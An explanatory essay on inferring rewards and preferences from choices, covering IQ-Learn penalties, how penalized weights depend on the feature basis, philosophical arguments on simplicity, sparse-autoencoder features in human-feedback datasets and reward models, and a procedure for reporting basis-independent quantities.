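Imitation learning trains a policy to behave like an expert, and some methods also infer a reward. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) trains a single function that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, and derives both the policy and the reward from it. The reward should be high for what the expert does and low for what the learner does. A penalty, typically on the squared reward, keeps the reward from growing without limit, and IQ-Learn averages that penalty over the expert's states and actions.

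The effect is easiest to see for one state-action pair, which the expert visits with frequency p_E and the learner with frequency p_L. If the penalty has coefficient c, the pair contributes

(p_E − p_L)r − c·p_E·r²

to the objective. This is largest at r = (p_E − p_L)/(2c·p_E), which has no lower limit as p_E approaches zero. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, report that the expert-only penalty causes instability when actions are continuous, and that Garg and colleagues in practice averaged over both the expert's and the learner's behaviour. With an equal mixture of the two, the best reward is

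r = (p_E − p_L) / (c(p_E + p_L)),

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c.

| Expert's frequency | Learner's frequency | Reward, expert-only penalty (c = 1) | Reward, mixture penalty (c = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | −4.5 | −0.82 |
| 0.01% | 10% | −499.5 | −1.00 |

Both penalties act on reward values, so they don't depend on how a neural network represents the reward, although the optimizer may still favour some rewards over others. But neither has a reference distribution suited to the courier's problem. The courier's two demonstrated routes, (1, 2) and (3, 6), earn 5 and 15 under all consistent weights, so an expert-only penalty is the same for all of those weights.

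The mixture covers more behaviour, but it changes as the learner trains. Once the learner visits every state-action pair as often as the expert does, the reward is zero everywhere. Al-Hafez and colleagues show that, apart from an entropy term, their objective amounts to a least-squares fit with one fixed target for the expert's behaviour and a lower one for the learner's (+1 and −1 when c = 1). The reward therefore works partly as a classifier that separates the expert from the current learner, which is useful for training but makes it a doubtful measure of the expert's trade-offs.

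The experiments mostly measure imitation. On simulated robots, LS-IQ matched or outperformed the methods it was compared with. Garg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the inferred and true rewards for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A high correlation is informative only if the cases vary enough. On the courier's two demonstrated routes, for example, any two consistent rewards would have a correlation of exactly 1. Garg and colleagues note that their recovered rewards depend on the dynamics of the environment, which makes them hard to reuse in other environments.

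### No rule can succeed with the data alone

A rule that uses no reference distribution has only the numbers in the courier's record to work with, the difference (1, 2) and the log-odds of 5. A short proof shows that no such rule can return the same reward in every basis.

Suppose the rule returns the weights w₀. Let w₁ be any other consistent weights, so that c·w₀ = c·w₁ = 5, and define

B = I + (w₁ − w₀)cᵀ/5.

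1. B is invertible. Since c·(w₁ − w₀) = 0, its inverse is I − (w₁ − w₀)cᵀ/5.
2. B carries w₀ to w₁, because Bw₀ = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀)(c·w₀)/5 = w₁.
3. Let the new features be φ′ = Bᵀφ. The recorded difference becomes Bᵀc = c + c(w₁ − w₀)·c/5 = c, so the numbers in the record are the same as before.
4. The rule sees the same numbers and returns w₀ again. By the transformation law, the weights w₀ on the new features express the reward that has weights Bw₀ = w₁ on the old ones.

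The rule has therefore selected two different rewards from the same behaviour.

For w₀ = (1, 2) and w₁ = (3, 1), the new features are 1.4φ₁ − 0.2φ₂ and 0.8φ₁ + 0.6φ₂. Two routes that differ by one quiet kilometre and two parks still differ by (1, 2) in the new features. But the test choice changes from (1, −1) to (1.6, 0.2), so the weights (1, 2) now give it a score of 2 instead of −1.

The proof does not apply to the squared-reward penalty because the penalty uses information beyond the record. If Σ is the identity matrix in the old basis, it becomes [[2, 1], [1, 1]] in the new one, and the penalty selects the weights (−1, 3), which give the same reward as (1, 2) in the old features.

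Choosing at random doesn't help. For any consistent w, Bw = w + (w₁ − w₀), so B shifts the line of consistent weights along itself. A basis-independent random choice would have to be equally likely to land in every stretch of the same length, which is impossible on an infinite line. The only basis-independent answer is the complete line, since B maps it onto itself. The same argument applies to any record that leaves a direction undetermined and has at least one non-zero score, with cᵀ/5 replaced by uᵀ/(u·w₀), where u is a combination of the recorded differences with u·w₀ ≠ 0.

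An analyst who wants a single reward must therefore also supply a reference distribution, a privileged list of features, or one of the alternatives below.

### Kernel norms

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two cases are. Each kernel defines a set of possible reward functions and a norm that is small for functions that change little between similar cases. If the kernel is a fixed function of the routes themselves, penalizing this norm requires no list of features.

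A kernel norm penalizes the reward function instead of the weights, but it often still depends on the choice of features. The simplest kernel is φ(x)·φ(y). Its norm is the length of the shortest weight vector that expresses the reward, so it depends on the basis just as an ordinary L2 penalty does. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/2), also depends on units. If the analyst measures in kilometres, two routes that differ only by one kilometre of quiet road have a similarity of 0.61. In units of 100 m, the distance between them is 10 and the similarity is practically zero. The kernel φ(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(y) is the same in every basis, but penalizing its squared norm, wᵀΣw, is the same as penalizing the average squared reward.

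Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, use kernels, which measure similarity, to infer rewards in large populations where each member responds to the population as a whole. They fix the kernel in advance and assume that the true reward belongs to the set of functions it defines. Linear rewards are a special case in which each feature measures similarity to one of a few chosen points. They fit the reward by gradient ascent, and because the kernel determines what counts as a short step, it can influence the result much as units do in ordinary gradient descent. In their kernel example, a model of consumer choice, the recovered policy closely matched the expert's, which supports the method as a way to reproduce behaviour, although the researchers had to supply the measure of similarity.

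### Centres of the consistent set

Another approach is to return a point in the middle of the consistent weights, such as their average (the centroid) or the point that maximizes the product of the slacks in the constraints (the analytic centre). Both give the same reward function after any invertible linear change of features, as long as the constraints change with them. This holds for the centroid because a linear map preserves proportions of volume, and for the analytic centre because the slack in each constraint does not change.

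The courier's line is infinite, so it has no centre until the analyst adds bounds. If the analyst assumes that neither quiet road nor parks can have a negative weight, the consistent weights run from (5, 0) to (0, 2.5), and both centres are (2.5, 1.25). Changing units doesn't affect this answer, because a non-negative weight stays non-negative after rescaling, but mixing features does. Suppose the analyst replaces quiet road with net quiet road, which deducts 200 m per park, and assumes non-negative weights on net quiet road and parks. The answer becomes (4.17, 0.42) in the original features, and the test score rises from 1.25 to 3.75.

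The analytic centre also depends on how often a constraint appears. Adding a second copy of the requirement that quiet road isn't bad moves the centre to (3.33, 0.83), although the set of permitted weights stays the same.

The procedure in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) starts by listing the goals of a task and finding measurable outcomes for them. It then uses a causal graph to help select a subset of those outcomes that is easy to measure. Finally, it fits the weights by asking someone to compare invented outcomes. At first, each weight can take any value between 0 and 1. Each question is chosen to cut the region of remaining possible weights through a centre, so either answer removes a substantial part of it.

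The starting cube depends on the units used, so the analytic centres do too. Shi and Knox's example outcomes include trip duration in seconds and trip cost in dollars. With just those two, the first centre gives them equal weight, and the first question is whether saving a second is worth a dollar. If duration were in minutes, the question would be whether saving a minute is worth a dollar.

Suppose the courier's true weights are (3, 1). An analyst working in kilometres first asks whether a quiet kilometre is worth more than a park. The courier says yes, which moves the centre to about (0.72, 0.28), so the analyst next asks whether a quiet kilometre is worth more than 2.6 parks. An analyst working in units of 100 m first asks whether 100 quiet metres are worth more than a park. The courier says no, so this analyst next asks whether a quiet kilometre is worth more than 3.8 parks. After two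 questions, the first analyst knows that the ratio of the weights is above 2.6, and the second knows that it is below 3.8.

Further answers bring both analysts to the correct ratio of 3, because each question tests the trade-off that the old record left open. The number of questions needed grows only in proportion to the number of features times a logarithm of the required precision. Shi and Knox also return the whole remaining region instead of a single point, so they don't present the last centre as a finding. The restriction to non-negative weights is the most important bound, since no number of questions can undo it. A courier with weights (7, −1) falls outside the cube in the original features but inside it when the features are net quiet road and parks. For such cases, Shi and Knox recommend a cube that runs from −1 to 1.

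### Counting features without choosing them

Sparsity depends on the basis because it counts non-zero weights on particular features. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) instead uses the rank of a matrix, which doesn't depend on the basis. The paper studies rewards that change over time, and each column of the matrix contains the rewards of all state-action pairs at one time step. The rank is the smallest number of features whose weighted sums can express every column, so minimizing it favours rewards that need few features, without requiring the features to be chosen in advance.

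Minimizing the rank cannot determine a reward that stays fixed over time, because all columns are then identical and every nonzero reward gives rank 1. Even when the reward changes, several solutions may tie for the lowest rank. Suppose the courier's morning choices fix w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 and the afternoon choices fix only w₁ = 2. Morning weights of (1, 2) with afternoon weights of (2, 4) give a matrix of rank 1, but so do morning weights of (3, 1) with afternoon weights of (2, 2/3).

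Shehab and colleagues tested the idea on a 5 × 5 grid with two true features, one for a home square and one for a water square, whose weights drifted over 50 time steps. They recovered both features well, but only up to a change of basis. Before comparing the result with the truth, they had to align the recovered features with the true ones and standardize the weights.

They also tested whether the inferred rewards carried over to two new grids, one with barriers and one with "sticky" squares that tend to trap the agent. When they inferred the reward from the expert's exact policy in the original grid, the resulting policies predicted the expert's behaviour in the new grids almost as well as policies from the true reward did. With barriers, the average log-likelihood was −1.252 for the inferred reward and −1.250 for the true one. With sticky squares, the figures were −1.244 and −1.222. An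 earlier method for changing rewards scored −1.355 with barriers and −1.278 with sticky squares. Predicting behaviour in new grids is better evidence than matching the original behaviour, but the test used one small environment whose true reward had two features.

A second method in the same paper minimizes the number of times the reward changes, which also doesn't depend on the choice of features. This method needs a lot of data when the analyst has to estimate the policy. When the reward truly changed five times, Shehab and colleagues found an average of 1.1 changes from 200,000 trajectories and all five from 8 million. Every fixed reward has zero changes, so this method can't choose between fixed rewards either.

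Minimizing the rank exactly is also computationally hard, so the researchers instead minimized the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Unlike the rank, the nuclear norm depends on the size of the rewards. If the analyst requires the reward to stay the same for T steps, the nuclear norm equals √T times the square root of the sum of squared rewards. The method then selects a single reward, the same one that the squared-reward penalty selects when μ gives every state-action pair the same probability.

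## Whether penalized weights show what people value

An L1 fit in kilometres gives the courier a weight of 0 on quiet road and 2.5 on parks. An analyst who concludes that the courier values parks and doesn't care about quiet is relying on an argument like this:

1. Several rewards fit the courier's choices equally well.
2. The penalty selects the simplest of them.
3. The simplest is probably the true one.
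4. Its weights are therefore the courier's values.

The first step is sound, because the district's record is consistent with every set of weights along a line. The second assumes that the same reward is simplest whichever features the analyst uses. The third assumes that people's rewards tend to be simple, and the last assumes that a reward fitted to someone's choices contains only their values.

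### Simplicity relative to a language

Any consistent reward can be the smallest in some feature basis, so the second step fails as stated. A defender might reply that many of those bases are contrived and no sensible analyst would use them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman considered a similar reply in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955).

Goodman calls an object "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but the grue rule predicts that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue.

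Goodman argues that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition is longer and mentions a date. He adds the word "bleen", which swaps the colours in the definition of "grue". People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so in their language "green" has the longer definition.

The courier's features have grue-like counterparts. The proof that no rule can succeed with the data alone used the features ψ₁ = 1.4φ₁ − 0.2φ₂ and ψ₂ = 0.8φ₁ + 0.6φ₂, which match quiet kilometres and parks on every recorded pair but differ from them on the test choice. These features look contrived to an analyst who starts with quiet kilometres and parks, but the number of parks is −0.8ψ₁ + 1.4ψ₂, which would look just as contrived to an analyst who had started with ψ₁ and ψ₂.

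David Lewis pointed out in a discussion of scientific laws, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), that any theory, however complicated, can be reduced to the short axiom that everything is F if we invent a predicate F that applies to exactly the things in worlds where the theory is true. An analyst does the same thing by adding a complicated reward to the list as a single feature and giving it the only non-zero weight.

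The algebra shows that the selected reward changes with the basis. Goodman and Lewis add that we cannot tell from the form of the features which basis to trust, so we need another reason to prefer one. Goodman proposed favouring words that people have often used in successful predictions. Lewis proposed that some properties are more natural than others. Both proposals would rule out ψ₁ and ψ₂. Neither helps us choose between kilometres and stretches of 100 m, which measure the same property in equally familiar terms, yet that choice reversed the prediction for the courier.

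If the complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, switching programming languages changes the complexity of any object by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This constant matters little for large objects, but the weights (1, 2) and (3, 1) take only a few symbols to write down, so it can easily exceed the difference in their complexity. For norms, no constant covers every change of units, because an analyst can make a unit as small as they like.

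### Simple explanations of a person

Even if everyone agrees on a language, the third step still needs a reason to expect the simplest account of a person to be true. The usual reason is that Occam's razor works well in science. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that the razor does not carry over to preferences.

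They divide a person into a reward and a planner, which is the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. For the courier, the logit model has been the planner throughout. Real planners include habits, mistakes and biases, and the analyst doesn't observe them separately. Even if the analyst knows the person's complete policy, at least three pairs always reproduce it:

- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else;
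- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same rewards multiplied by −1;
- a planner that ignores rewards and follows the policy, with a reward of zero everywhere.

None of these three pairs is a believable account of anyone's preferences, but no pair that reproduces the policy, including the true one, can be simpler than they are by more than a constant. The proof compares program lengths. Given any planner and reward that reproduce the policy, a short fixed program can run the planner on the reward and output the policy, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the pair. Another short program can turn the policy into any of the three pairs, so each of them is at most slightly more complex than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the true pair to be considerably more complex than these three, because it separates what the person wants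 from the errors they make, and the policy alone doesn't contain that information.

The same choices can also fit opposite values, an ambiguity that a change of features cannot produce. A courier with weights (3, 1) who tends to take the route with the higher score behaves exactly like a courier with weights (−3, −1) who tends to take the one with the lower score. The two weight vectors have the same L1 and L2 size in every basis, so neither penalty favors one over the other, and no further record of choices could separate the two accounts. Analysts exclude the second account by assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer. That assumption seems safe for a courier choosing between streets, but less safe for someone who is addicted or procrastinating.

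The result rules out a general appeal to Occam's razor, but the narrower claim that the weights people put on certain features are usually small or mostly zero might well be true. The result doesn't show that IRL fails once the analyst has fixed the planner. With the logit model, for example, the weights are unique if the comparisons vary in every direction.

### When sparse weights are a reasonable hypothesis

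Features in a reward model are rarely arbitrary. A courier, for example, can see a park, has a word for it and may mention it when explaining a detour. If people decide by weighing a few such things, a reward written in terms of these features may have few nonzero weights. The claim that few of the features matter is then an ordinary hypothesis about the courier. An L1 penalty is a good way to use this hypothesis, since Ng showed how much it reduces the data needed when the hypothesis is true.

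An analyst can also base a penalty on evidence from other people. Suppose the weights of a hundred other couriers are well determined. The spread of those weights gives a prior for the next courier, and if the analyst keeps the correlations between the weights, the prior gives the same predictions in every basis. Unlike a default penalty, this prior could turn out to be wrong, for example if the next courier differs from the others.

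To test the sparsity hypothesis itself, the analyst needs choices in which the features vary separately. Three sparse rewards explain the courier's record perfectly. The table gives the probability, under each reward, that the courier takes a route that differs from the alternative only in having one more park or one more quiet kilometre.

| Hypothesis | Weights (quiet km, parks) | One more park | One more quiet km |
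| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only parks matter | (0, 2.5) | 92% | 50% |
| Only quiet matters | (5, 0) | 50% | 99% |
| Only total amenity matters | (1.67, 1.67) | 84% | 84% |

About seven choices of the first kind would usually be enough to favour one of the first two hypotheses over the other by 20 to 1. The test also compares bases, because the third reward is sparse only when the features are the sum and the difference. All three hypotheses could be wrong. For example, a courier who takes the extra park 62% of the time and the extra quiet kilometre 98% of the time has weights of (4, 0.5), which are not sparse in either basis.

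### When predictions are enough

Some analysts don't care what the weights mean as long as the model predicts behaviour. This is a reasonable position, and for some choices it avoids the problem completely. Suppose the record fixes Cw = b, and the feature difference x in a new choice is a weighted sum of recorded differences, x = Cᵀa. Every consistent w then gives the same score,

w·x = a·(Cw) = a·b,

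so the basis and the penalty make no difference. If one route has two more quiet kilometres and four more parks than another, it scores 10 under every reward that fits the courier's record.

The test choice isn't a multiple of (1, 2), so even an analyst who only wants predictions has to choose a basis here. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) make a similar distinction in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of route and activity choice. They write that accuracy on held-out trips measures performance for the people, network and actions in the data. A reward that reproduces those trips may still fail to predict the response to a new toll or a closed road.

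Rawat and Rust describe a case where the distinction mattered. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that past data could not show directly how people would respond to a lower one. Economists estimated car owners' preferences with a model of the whole car market and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. The forecast depends on the estimated preferences still holding at tax rates that people have not faced.

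Judging whether someone is better off also takes more than predicting their choices. The couriers with weights (3, 1) and (−3, −1) make the same choices everywhere, but if the city builds a park on every route, the first gains and the second loses. The city can't find out which courier it has by testing how accurately the weights predict choices.

The last step of the argument infers a person's values from a reward, and it can fail even if the reward predicts well. Tran and colleagues imagine a parent who drives around a toll road on the way to school and work. The parent may dislike paying, or may have a school deadline, no access to a vehicle or incomplete information. The detour may also reflect congestion or a gap in the GPS trace. A flexible reward model can make all six explanations look like a preference. The remedy is to record deadlines, available vehicles and prices, and to exclude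 impossible options from the choice set rather than treat them as options the person dislikes.

### Preferences read off learned features

The defence of sparse weights relied on features that people recognise. Chatbot reward models usually start from the numbers inside a language model, which people don't recognise. To make those numbers readable, researchers increasingly use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites them as a weighted sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active for any one input. The researchers then describe each direction in words by looking at the inputs that activate it. The feature basis in these studies is therefore itself fitted.

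#### What's In My Human Feedback?

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) apply this to seven datasets of choices between two texts. Six contain chatbot responses (LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture), and the seventh contains Reddit comments ranked by votes. An embedding model turns each text into 1,536 numbers. For each dataset, the researchers train a separate autoencoder on the differences between the numbers for the two texts in each pair. Each autoencoder has 32 features, and an average of four are active per pair.

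A language model then describes each feature from five pairs where its value is large. To check the description, another model labels 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if its values correlate significantly with the labels. Finally, a separate logistic regression for each feature predicts which text people chose, using that feature and the difference in length.

Movva and colleagues standardize the features and the length difference, and they mention no penalty on the weights in this regression. "Sparse" means that few features are active in each pair, and all 32 weights could still be non-zero. The penalty effects described for the courier therefore don't apply directly to the main results, but two related issues do.

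A standardized weight gives the effect of one standard deviation in the dataset used to fit it, so the ranking of features depends on how much each one varies there. Fitting one feature at a time also credits it with the effects of any unrecorded or omitted feature that varies with it. For the courier, separate regressions would give 5 per quiet kilometre and 2.5 per park. Each explains the whole record, so adding them would predict log-odds of 10 instead of 5. Movva and colleagues partly address this second problem by fitting the ten strongest features jointly in each of five datasets, where 47 of the 50 remained significant.

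The features predict choices fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.672 over five datasets (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned from a language model. They achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so the listed features miss most of what is predictable on HH-RLHF.

After adjusting for length, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate on LMArena by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. On Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered the predicted win rate by 34 points. The annotators seem to have been rejecting irrelevant advice. For example, when someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the annotator preferred a response that recommended a black tuxedo to one that recommended renting or thrift shopping.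 A dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

Movva and colleagues checked the features against annotators' own explanations in 5,000 comparisons. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. This modestly supports the idea that the features resemble the reasons people give. Three outside researchers also rated all 47 of the jointly significant features as interpretable and 41 as helpful.

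In the most convincing test, the researchers reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, then trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on a safety benchmark, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its other scores stayed about the same. The researchers had used the feature to find the choices that were making the reward model unsafe, which is useful whatever the feature's weight means.

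They also repeated the analysis on HH-RLHF with another random seed and another embedding model, and found features with similar descriptions, but did not report whether the weights were similar. The number of features is less robust because it depends on the size of the autoencoder. Increasing that size from 32 to 128 features raised the number of distinct interpretable features in Community Alignment from 24 to 72, but did not make predictions across the seven datasets more accurate. Neither 24 nor 72 can therefore be read as the number of preferences annotators have.

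A later experiment, which adapts the weights to individual annotators, does use a penalty. Its strength for each feature depends on how much the annotators differ on that feature, as in the example of the hundred couriers. Rescaling a feature would change the estimated spread to match, so the prediction would stay the same. Annotators differed most over prose versus bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but the model estimates that 18% preferred prose.

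#### Weights inside a reward model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the features into the reward model itself, which they call SARM. They train an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, with sixteen times as many features as the layer has dimensions. They then discard the later layers, freeze the autoencoder's encoder and compute the reward as a weighted sum of the active features. They fit the weights to pairwise comparisons, using the same logit model as for the courier.

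Zhang and colleagues interpret individual weights, such as those on features for calculations and programming (0.000801), ethical considerations (0.000706), and harmful advice (−0.000877). The signs are plausible, but a feature contributes its weight times its activation, so the weights alone don't show that the model rewards programming more than ethics. If the ethics feature were typically twice as active, it would contribute more. The layers below the autoencoder also keep training with the weights, so a change in the activations could offset a change in a weight.

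The researchers multiplied the weight of a safety feature by a constant to show that the features give control over the model. Rewards for the preferred responses to safety questions rose, and other rewards hardly changed. This is good evidence about which responses activate the feature. But the result is about the reward model, so it does not show whether the people who supplied the comparisons care about safety as much as the weight suggests.

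The largest version of SARM scored 73.6 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, while the best of the other models compared scored 72.5. A version with a randomly initialized encoder of the same size scored 68.4, so the learned features help, but a model can predict preferences quite well without them. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also starts from autoencoder features and passes 256 of them through a small nonlinear network. Each feature's effect then depends on the others, so the model has no single weight per feature to interpret.

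#### Are the learned features the right units?

Reading preferences off the weights would be much easier to defend if autoencoders found the one correct list of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using language models, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features cannot be divided further.

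Researchers tested completeness by moving features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of the added features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed something. They tested divisibility by training a second autoencoder on the features of the first. A feature for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger autoencoders were therefore more complete but often had features that combined simpler ones.

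Leask and colleagues explain the combinations with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can use six features, one for each colour and shape, and needs two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can use nine features, one for each combination, and the sparsity penalty favours this because a blue square then needs only one.

Choosing between the six features and the nine changes both how heavily a reward is penalized and which rewards can be expressed. Rewarding everything blue takes one non-zero weight with the six features and three with the nine, which triples both the L1 and the L2 penalty, as splitting the courier's parks would. Rewarding only blue squares takes one non-zero weight with the nine features, but no weighted sum of the six can express it. Leask and colleagues conclude that the size of the dictionary is a subjective choice and recommend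 trying several sizes.

The features can also change when the size stays the same. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations of the language model GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature from one run had a close match in about 75% of the others. Many features reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. But the features in this smaller group spanned similar subspaces from run to run, so different runs seem to have described the same region with different bases. Similarly, one seed might give the courier's analyst quiet kilometres and parks, while another might give their sum and difference.

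The findings are encouraging for the stable features, which carried most of the information the language model used. For the other features, an analyst would do better to report the group's combined contribution than any single weight.

Researchers are also trying to make the features more reproducible. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts an autoencoder as identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data give approximately the same features, apart from changes in order and sign, the same changes that leave an L1 penalty unaffected. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes computing the active features separately for each input instead of with a single linear encoder, and reports near-perfect recovery of the true features in synthetic tests. Reproducible features would remove an arbitrary source of variation, but they need not be the right ones for describing values. If every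 analyst in the city used kilometres, they would all get the same weights for the courier, but those weights would still depend on the choice of unit.

### Quantities that survive a change of features

Some statements about a reward do not depend on the basis. The table shows one reward, with weights (3, 1) on quiet kilometres and parks, in three bases. The third basis contains the index 3φ₁ + φ₂ and parks.

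| Quantity | Quiet km, parks | Quiet 100 m, parks | Index, parks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | (3, 1) | (0.3, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Sum of absolute weights | 4 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Number of non-zero weights | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Parks worth as much as one quiet km | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Score on the test choice | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of taking the quieter route | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The last three rows concern outcomes that can be described without mentioning the feature list. In any basis, the analyst can find a rate of exchange by dividing the reward for one described change by the reward for another, such as the reward for one more quiet kilometre with the same parks by the reward for one more park with the same quiet road. Using the ratio of the fitted weights instead can go wrong, because in the third basis the weight on parks is zero even though parks add to the reward.

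These quantities don't depend on how the analyst writes a given reward, but they do depend on which reward the penalty selects. In the courier's district, a quiet kilometre is worth half a park under (1, 2) and three parks under (3, 1). Reporting a rate of exchange instead of raw weights makes the claim meaningful, but the record still has to support it.

Rates of exchange are also easier to compare between people than differences in reward are. A more erratic courier has smaller logit weights on every feature, but dividing one weight by another to get the rate of exchange cancels this out.

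#### The value of time

Travel researchers have long reported the value of time, the amount of money a traveller would give up to save an hour. It equals the weight on time divided by the weight on cost. If each minute lowers the courier's reward by 0.2 and each euro spent lowers it by 1, time is worth €0.20 a minute, or €12 an hour. Measuring in hours and cents changes the weights to 12 and 0.01 but gives the same value of time.

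A penalty can still spoil the estimate. Suppose every recorded choice is between a faster route and one that takes ten minutes longer and costs €1 less, and the courier takes the faster one 73% of the time (log-odds of 1). If a is the cost in reward of a minute and c that of a euro, the record fixes

10a − c = 1.

The smallest weights under L2 are about a = 0.099 and c = −0.0099. The negative c means that this courier enjoys paying, and changing the units doesn't change its sign.

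Even without the penalty, if we assume that the courier would rather keep the money, the record shows that the courier's time is worth more than €6 an hour, because 10a is greater than c and so ten minutes are worth more than €1. This holds in every basis. If the record also included choices in which saving ten minutes costs €3, and the courier took the faster route in 27% of them, we would have 10a − 3c = −1. Combined with the earlier equation, this gives a = 0.2 and c = 1, or €12 an hour.

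Tran and colleagues note that such a figure also requires that price and time don't vary with something the analyst left out. If toll roads are smoother as well as faster, part of the €12 pays for the smooth surface.

#### Weights that depend on the range

The same issue arises when decision analysts score attributes from 0 to 1. The weight on an attribute then measures the value of going from its worst level to its best, so it depends on the options under consideration. For example, a courier might value a quiet kilometre at 3 and a park at 1. If the routes have zero to four quiet kilometres and zero to two parks, the full ranges are worth 12 and 2, and quiet gets 86% of the total weight. If they have zero to one quiet kilometre and zero to six parks, the ranges are worth 3 and 6, and quiet gets 33%.

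The courier's preferences are the same in both cases, but the question "How important is quiet?" has no answer until someone specifies how much quiet is at stake. The standardized weights that Movva and colleagues report also depend on how much each feature varies, measured by its standard deviation instead of its range. These weights are suitable for finding the features that most influence choices in a given dataset, but less suitable for comparing two datasets. To make that comparison, Movva and colleagues had a language model label the same named features in each dataset and compared the changes in win rate.

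### A procedure for reporting inferred preferences

The analyst should first write down the questions the study is meant to answer, as choices or exchanges between described outcomes, and then list several feature bases that a reasonable colleague might have used, before seeing the results from any of them. For the courier, these could include two units of distance, the sum and difference, and standardization over all routes. For learned features, they should include several random seeds and dictionary sizes.

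The analyst then fits the reward in each basis and compares the answers to the questions, not the weights. Computing the highest and lowest answers among all rewards that fit about equally well also helps, because this range doesn't depend on the basis and shows whether the fits agree because of the data. The table shows the results for three questions about how likely the courier is to choose a route that differs from the alternative as described. The last row allows any reward that fits the record, provided that neither quiet road nor parks are bad.

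| Basis and penalty | Two more quiet km, four more parks | One more park | One more quiet km, one fewer park |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kilometres, L2 | over 99.9% | 88% | 27% |
| 100 m units, L2 | over 99.9% | 52% | 99% |
| Sum and difference, L1 | over 99.9% | 84% | 50% |
| Standardized over all routes, L2 | over 99.9% | 91% | 14% |
| Every reward that fits | over 99.9% | 50–92% | 8–99% |

The analyst should report the first answer without qualification. For the second, all four fits predict that the courier leans towards the extra park, but this already follows from the assumption that parks aren't bad. Without that assumption, the weights (7, −1) also fit, and under them the courier avoids parks. The analyst can report the prediction along with the assumption. The third answer is undetermined, so the report should give the range.

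The analyst can also use the columns where the fits disagree to decide what to record next. In this case, the analyst should offer the courier pairs of routes in which one has an extra quiet kilometre and the other an extra park. Suppose the courier takes the quieter route in 88 of 100 such choices. The log-odds are then about 2, with a margin of error of about 0.6. Together with the old record, this puts the reward per park between about 0.8 and 1.2 and the reward per quiet kilometre between about 2.6 and 3.4. With a small enough penalty, all four bases now give nearly the same reward. Recording 100 choices takes five days at twenty a day.

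Movva and colleagues found something similar when they adapted a model to individual annotators. With only a few conversations per person, picking those with the most variation in the feature improved predictions more than picking at random. If no one can collect such choices, for instance because the deliveries are long past, the record supports nothing narrower than the range in the last row.
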